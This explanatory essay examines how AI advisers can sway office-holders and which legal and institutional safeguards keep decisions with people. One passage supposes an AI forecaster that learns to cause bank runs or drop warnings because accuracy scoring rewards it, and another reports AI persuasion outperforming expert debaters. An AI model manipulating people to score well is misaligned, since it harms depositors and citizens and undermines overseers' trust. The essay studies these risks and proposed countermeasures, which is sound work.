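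The system has three proposed uses: helping scientists, helping to develop safer AI, and checking what AI agents propose to do. As a checker, it would estimate the chance that an action causes harm and block the action if that chance is above a limit that people have set. If an agent proposes shutting a pumping station for repairs and the estimated chance of a serious flood is 3%, a 1% limit would block the shutdown, while a 5% limit would allow it. Whoever sets the limit therefore makes much of the decision, as with Lavender's threshold.

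Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer and more accurate with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and adding computing power brings the system closer to it. A real system would only approximate that solution, and the paper proposes a research plan and does not test a finished system.

Even if it works, a system with no aims of its own can serve someone else's. A campaign manager could ask it to estimate the chance of victory under each of 1,000 strategies, and could then carry out the best one. The system would only have answered questions, but the manager and the system together would act much like an agent whose goal is to win. Probabilities also cannot settle what a government should value, such as whether a flood fund should protect the most homes or the most expensive ones.

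### Forecasts that make themselves true

Accurate answers can still do harm, because publishing a forecast can change what happens. Banks lend out most of their deposits and can't repay everyone at once, so it makes sense to withdraw your money if you expect everyone else to. In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed that a sound bank can therefore survive or collapse depending on what its depositors expect.

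Suppose depositors trust an AI forecaster completely. If it forecasts a 5% chance of a run on a bank, they stay calm, and runs follow in 5% of such cases. If it forecasts a 95% chance, they rush to withdraw their savings, and runs follow in 95% of cases. Both forecasts are accurate, so someone who checked the forecaster's record would find nothing wrong with either, even though the 95% forecast causes runs that destroy banks.

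Scoring forecasts for accuracy doesn't discourage harmful ones. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a run, 0 for none), so lower is better. A 5% forecast averages 0.0475 if a run follows 5% of the time, and a 95% forecast averages the same if a run follows 95% of the time. If panic is more predictable than calm, the harmful forecast scores better. A 99% forecast that causes a run 99% of the time averages 0.0099, much better than the harmless 5% forecast. A system trained only to minimise this score could learn to cause panics without any malice.

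A private forecast can look wrong because someone acted on it. Suppose an AI adviser tells only the finance minister that a bank run is 95% likely, and she prevents it by guaranteeing deposits. The warning was useful, but the record shows a confident forecast of something that didn't happen. If developers train the system on that record, they teach it to stop giving warnings that people act on.

Bengio and colleagues suggest having Scientist AI make its predictions for an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect on events. It would then gain nothing from influencing depositors. Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke had earlier proposed a related design in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). A random event sometimes hides the system's answer from everyone until the outcome is known, and only the hidden answers count towards its score. If 5 answers in 100 are hidden, the system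 has no reason to influence anyone with the other 95.

This removes the incentive to manipulate, but it can make the published forecast wrong. Suppose a bank run has a 30% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and announcing 30% frightens depositors enough to raise the chance to 70%. The system will report 30%, because that is the correct figure if no forecast is published. A minister deciding whether to publish it needs to know that doing so would raise the chance to 70%.

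Bengio and colleagues would add a second check, in which another copy of the system blocks any prediction whose influence on the world would break ethical guidelines, for example by swaying an election. Somebody would have to write those guidelines. Withholding a prediction can also reveal what it was. If the system normally publishes a forecast for every bank and leaves one out one week, depositors may infer that the bank is in trouble.

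### How well does AI persuade?

A system that only answers questions can affect the world only through its readers, so its power depends heavily on how persuasive it is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading LLMs with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a partner who might be human or AI, and rated it again.

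The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had voted on which issues to argue, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The AI also moved people 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, they narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

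The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Without those limits, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12, and the number of claims strongly predicted how persuasive a group was. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell which partners were making things up. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that earlier research similarly found that the factual richness of answers mattered more than tailoring them to the individual, though studies of tailoring disagree.

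These results are worrying for government, where long documents full of facts are normal. Knowing about the issue helped people resist the AI only a little. Its lead over the human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little and 5.4 among those who knew more. But unlike the participants, a minister can put the document aside for a day, ask a colleague to check a figure or hear from someone who disagrees.

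AI also changed what people did with real money. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. But donating part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller step than approving a budget.

Most of the persuasion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the policy experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. This fading would do more to protect a pension reform that a government debates for a year than a decision that a minister signs the same afternoon. An office-holder may also consult the same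 system every day, and the experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues think several groups could gain from persuasive AI. Rich campaigns and governments could buy the most persuasive systems. Even if everyone had equal access, the suppliers could sway a debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and local campaigners compete with richer opponents.

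The AI in these experiments was instructed to persuade, so the results show what it can do for someone who wants to change people's minds. They don't show that a system would try to do this for its own aims, or that an adviser already in use has changed a government's policy. To show either, researchers would need evidence from real decisions. A ministry could randomly assign each of 400 funding proposals to one of two models to summarise, then compare the minister's decisions. If she approved 60% of the proposals summarised by one model and 45% of those summarised by the other, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers would then have to look at which proposals benefited to find out whose aims the difference served.

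## Which safeguards keep decisions with office-holders?

If a ministry found that one model's summaries were swaying its minister, it would still need a way to limit that influence. European law gives rights to people affected by automated decisions and puts duties on the makers and users of some AI systems. Institutions can also change how their own staff work, and researchers have tested several such changes, mostly in small experiments.

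### When a score is the decision

The best-known legal limit is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

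The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Case C‑634/21* (2023) that the word "solely" doesn't always exclude advisory AI systems, even though a person makes the final decision. SCHUFA, a German company, sells scores that estimate how likely someone is to repay a debt. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked for details, SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

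Article 22 applied only if there was a decision, based solely on automated processing, that significantly affected OQ. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. To assess the effect, the court relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. It concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

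The court also reasoned that if the score counted only as preparation, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no decision. The bank could not explain the score either, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it. Two companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court placed legal duties on SCHUFA because it held real authority, even though the bank kept the formal authority to refuse.

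The ruling depends heavily on how banks behave. An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) finds it less clear that a score is itself a decision, and attributes the ruling to the German court's factual finding. That finding has the same weakness as an override rate, because it doesn't show how many of these applicants the banks would have refused without the score.

Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's highest administrative court considered a similar question about a public employment service. *Automated Administrative Decisions* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) traces the connection between the two cases. The service's software estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and helped sort them into groups. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a counsellor made the final decision on the group and had to record it if the jobseeker firmly disagreed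 with the assessment. The court held that the software's result can itself be an automated decision if it decisively guides the counsellor, even when the counsellor makes the final decision. The court later applied the same general test to credit reports in a ruling reproduced by gesetzefinden.at (2026).

### Proving that the score mattered

A rejected customer can't see how a bank made its decision, so her rights depend on who has to prove what. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes how German courts disagreed about this. A Leipzig court required only an abstract risk that the Schufa credit score was decisive, while higher courts in Nuremberg and Munich required specific proof that it had determined the individual decision.

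On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned rulings in which a Dresden court had ordered SCHUFA to tell four people how it weighted the main factors in their scores. It did so because the Dresden court had not established that the scores had harmed anyone, according to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026). But the federal court also made harm much easier to prove. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026) explains that if SCHUFA sends a company a score and the company turns the customer down soon afterwards, courts will now presume that the score was decisive.

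The presumption will sometimes be wrong, since the bank may have refused for another reason, but it is sensible because almost nobody could use the right without it. An article in German, *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), welcomes the easier proof but objects that people can demand a full explanation only after losing a loan or a flat. A German law due to take effect on 20 November 2026 partly answers this objection. Reuters reports that it will require SCHUFA to explain its calculations even if the score has done no harm.

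Regulators have also begun to apply the SCHUFA judgment. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority barred the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring a complainant for automated decisions without her consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. But Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed weakening it as part of a package to simplify digital rules. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft by the member states left this proposal out. The member states approved their position on the package in October 2026, but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026).

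Article 22 protects individuals, so a town that loses a flood-defence grant can't rely on it, and it doesn't apply when a cabinet asks an AI system about pension policy. Its main remedy is human intervention, but a reviewer who has two minutes and sees the same score may confirm the decision without properly reviewing it.

### What overseers have to know

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Under Article 14, makers of high-risk systems must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard that output, stop the system and stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before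 anyone acts on it.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. The law moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026) shows that Parliament and the member states had both settled on these dates by April. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits, but not summarising a file for a minister. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes.

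Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that naming the bias in the Act achieves much. It is hard to prove in a particular case, and the Act requires the maker to enable awareness of it, although much of the problem comes from how an organisation uses the system. An experiment in Pakistan supports their doubts. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors who had taken 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate an LLM's answers critically. Half received sound LLM advice on six cases, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The second group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the first. All the doctors had taken the course, so the experiment doesn't show whether it helped, but it does show that trained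 doctors can still be misled by wrong advice.

### Can people supervise because a law tells them to?

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight required, and that the policies do harm by making it acceptable to use a flawed or controversial system on the grounds that someone is overseeing it. When the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker who approved its output.

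Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, before they adopt one. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. Under these rules, Poland's job-centre software would have needed approval before it was used. Parliament didn't know about the targets built into the software until after it was in use.

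One reply is that some people do supervise well. The call screeners in Allegheny County followed faulty scores less often than sound ones. But this is the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce, and the screeners had information that the score left out. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) offer another reply in *Humans in the Loop*, arguing that lawmakers may want a person involved for reasons other than catching errors, such as hearing the applicant out, answering for the result or keeping the service running when the software breaks down. These are good reasons to keep a person involved, provided the agency doesn't also rely on that person to catch errors they can't see.

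Green's proposed public review suits a system that will score a million benefit claims, but few governments would hold one for every chatbot used to shorten memos. Officials might also respond to the requirement by using personal chatbot accounts without telling anyone. Even where a public vote isn't practical, the burden of proof is worth keeping, so an agency that says its staff will catch errors should be able to say how many they catch.

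AlgorithmWatch's Marsh reviewed British, German, Swiss and EU guidance on chatbots and found that it repeatedly demanded human oversight without saying what it involves. Britain's AI Playbook tells officials to "review and validate AI outputs", which assumes that they can tell what the AI contributed. German federal guidelines call for traceable results but let each authority decide which steps can use AI without losing traceability. Marsh found the same vagueness in the AI strategy of the EU's Court of Justice, although the court had closely examined the role of a credit score in its SCHUFA ruling. Swiss guidance comes closer to a usable rule because it requires officials to be able to justify any decision they base on a chatbot's output.

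Marsh describes his review as preliminary, but he raises useful questions, such as what a reader should do with a label saying that AI helped write a document. He also points out that someone who skims an answer and approves it is technically "in the loop". Most of the guidance addresses the risks of false statements and discrimination, so following it would not have preserved the engineers' warning about the pumps.

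### Deciding before seeing the advice

An institution can ask officials to write down their own answer before the system reveals its recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with making people wait for the advice or click to request it. Their 199 participants chose ingredients to replace in a meal, with help from a simulated AI. These measures reduced over-reliance compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation straight away, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Ibrahim and colleagues list a low inclination towards such thinking among the causes of over-reliance, so these measures may be least effective for the officials most likely to over-rely on AI.

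Later results are less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. Those who gave their own diagnosis first scored 82% and those who saw the AI's suggestions first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians with conventional resources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 90%.

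So recording a judgement first seems to make people more independent, but not necessarily better at spotting bad advice. Independence alone can be harmful. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the caseworker rejected more good recommendations than bad ones.

The record is also valuable because it shows what officials would have done without the software. Spanish police could use such records to find out how often officers give way to VioGén, which its 95% agreement rate can't show. An agency doesn't need them for every case. In the office described earlier, which handles 90 claims a day, deciding nine of them from scratch before looking at the recommendation would take an extra half-hour each, or three quarters of one caseworker's day in total.

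### Unranked options and second opinions

A system can also present options with the evidence for and against each, without recommending one. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that people made more accurate decisions this way than with a recommendation, and relied less on the AI when it was wrong. They also ignored good advice slightly more often. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, found that people made better choices when they received an explanation, with or without a recommendation. Those who received only the explanation also learned something about nutrition, but those who received a recommendation as well did not, even if they had chosen for themselves first.

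An AI adviser can leave out the ranking when a director is choosing between three flood-defence designs, but not when there are 400 applications, which the director can't read without some way of sorting them. Even without a ranking, the system still controls the agenda because it chooses which three designs the director sees. The software should also shuffle the order for each reader, since the first item on a list may influence the choice.

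A second adviser might add the missing option. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) found that when people were always shown a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation, they followed bad advice less often, but also good advice. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI model. When people could choose whether to ask a person for a second opinion, they sometimes followed bad advice less often without following good advice less often. Asking only when in doubt also requires fewer second opinions, but it helps only people who have doubts, and the staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence apparently had none. The second adviser must also make different mistakes from the first.

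### Reasons for saying yes

Polish job centres asked officials for reasons only when they disagreed with the software. An agency could ask for reasons whether officials agree or disagree. Marsh proposes a similar draft principle, under which officials would show how they "challenged or accepted the AI's choices".

Some old evidence suggests that having to justify oneself helps. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants in a flight simulation made fewer errors of omission and commission if they had been told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Shaw and Nave's bonuses and feedback also made people reject more wrong answers. In both studies, people expected someone to check whether they were right. A box labelled "reason for agreement" that nobody reads probably won't have the same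 effect, and Marsh himself asks whether documentation changes behaviour or only creates paperwork.

Writing reasons for 90 claims a day, at two minutes each, would take a caseworker three hours, and caseworkers would soon be tempted to have an LLM write them. A supervisor could instead pick three approved claims at random each day and ask the caseworker to explain them in person. This would take perhaps half an hour and be harder to fake, because the caseworker wouldn't know in advance which claims the supervisor would pick.

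### Fifty planted errors

An agency can plant errors to find out whether its reviewers catch them, which none of these measures shows. Suppose it mixes 50 recommendations it knows are wrong with 950 it has checked and found sound, and its staff review all 1,000 in the normal way. If they catch 10 of the 50, the catch rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. Even with this small sample, the agency would know that its staff don't catch most errors. With 200 planted errors and 40 caught, the interval would narrow to between 15% and 26%.

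The agency must also count how many sound recommendations the staff reject. If they reject 190 of the 950, that is 20%, the same rate at which they reject wrong ones, so their review is no better than rejecting files at random. If they reject only 10, their review does some good, though four in five errors still get through.

Airports have used a version of this test for years. Software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and tells the screener afterwards whether she spotted them. Jones and colleagues found that people need this kind of feedback before they stop trusting a bad adviser. An official who learns that she missed a planted error may read later advice more carefully.

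Planting too many errors can make reviewers look better than they are. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only one in a hundred did. If real errors are rare, the agency should plant only a few over several months. It also has to remove them before they affect anyone. A military headquarters could run the test only in an exercise, but planting a few outdated files in one might have shown Central Command's staff that Maven didn't flag them.

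The errors should include omissions. The flood-fund ministry could put ten excellent applications through the system and see whether anyone retrieves those it discards. It could also remove the engineers' warning about the pumps from a summary and see whether anyone asks about power cuts. If an expert needs an hour to prepare each case, 50 cases take less than two weeks of one person's time, which costs little compared with most government software. The main obstacle is probably embarrassment, since an agency that finds its staff catch 20% of the errors may have to disclose that.

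### Working without the system

An official who catches an error still needs to know how to do the work properly, and an institution whose staff have forgotten how can't easily leave its vendor. Aviation offers some evidence about which skills fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. If officials are similar, they may lose the ability to judge cases long before they lose routine skills such as filling in forms.

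Deciding a tenth of claims from scratch would give caseworkers regular practice, though nobody has established how much they need. An agency could also switch the system off for a day each quarter. If the work stops, the agency learns that it depends on its vendor, and can act on this before the vendor raises the price. Both measures require labour that the software would have saved, and managers who bought it to cut staff will want to cut this labour too. Kedah made a similar trade-off when it accepted a slightly less efficient administration that its own officials could run.

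An expiry date forces an institution to decide whether to keep a system instead of keeping it by default. No trial seems to have tested this for AI advice, but legislatures have long used expiry dates. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave several surveillance powers an expiry date, then renewed them repeatedly. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, one of the powers briefly lapsed, and Congress restored it only in a form that ended the bulk collection. The expiry date did little until people had new information, so before a government renews a contract for an AI system, it should require the results of tests in which errors were planted in the system's advice. It should also require a report on the department's most recent day of working without the system, because a renewal vote means little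 if the department can no longer do so.

### Protection against a shared system

Most of these measures help one official with one case. They do less about dependence on a vendor, and even less about errors that one system repeats across many institutions.

| Measure | One official's errors | Dependence on a vendor | Errors shared by many institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | Mixed evidence | Helps if it keeps skills alive | Little effect |
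| Options without a ranking | Some evidence | Little effect | No effect if all see the same options |
| Second adviser | Some evidence | Helps if it could replace the first | Helps if its errors differ |
| Reasons for agreeing | Some evidence if someone checks | No effect | Little effect |
| Retained skills | Probably helps | Helps most | Helps if staff judge independently |
| Expiry date | No direct effect | Helps if staff can work without the system | Little effect |
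| Planted errors | Measures them | No effect | Can reveal them if institutions compare results |

No single institution can see a shared error from its own records, so Marsh argues that safeguards must compare AI use across users. A central audit office could give the same 50 planted errors to twenty ministries. Each ministry might catch 10, but if they all catch the same 10, the other 40 will get past all twenty.

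An audit office or regulator would also need to know which model each ministry uses, including the models that differently named products run on. It could then require some ministries to use a different model or to do part of their work without AI. This would cost money and leave some ministries with a system they consider second best. As with the ten banks, no ministry has a good reason to accept these drawbacks on its own.

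Law can regulate a shared adviser more directly. SCHUFA's score can count as a decision, so the legal duties that come with a decision fall on SCHUFA, and a better explanation or a corrected formula reaches the customers of every lender that buys the score. Removing credit ratings from American financial rules instead gave firms fewer reasons to rely on the rating agencies, but many investors kept using the ratings. A government that wants to limit a shared AI adviser may need both to regulate the supplier and to reduce reliance on it, because a well-supervised supplier can still be wrong and a ministry that is free to leave may have no other supplier to switch to.
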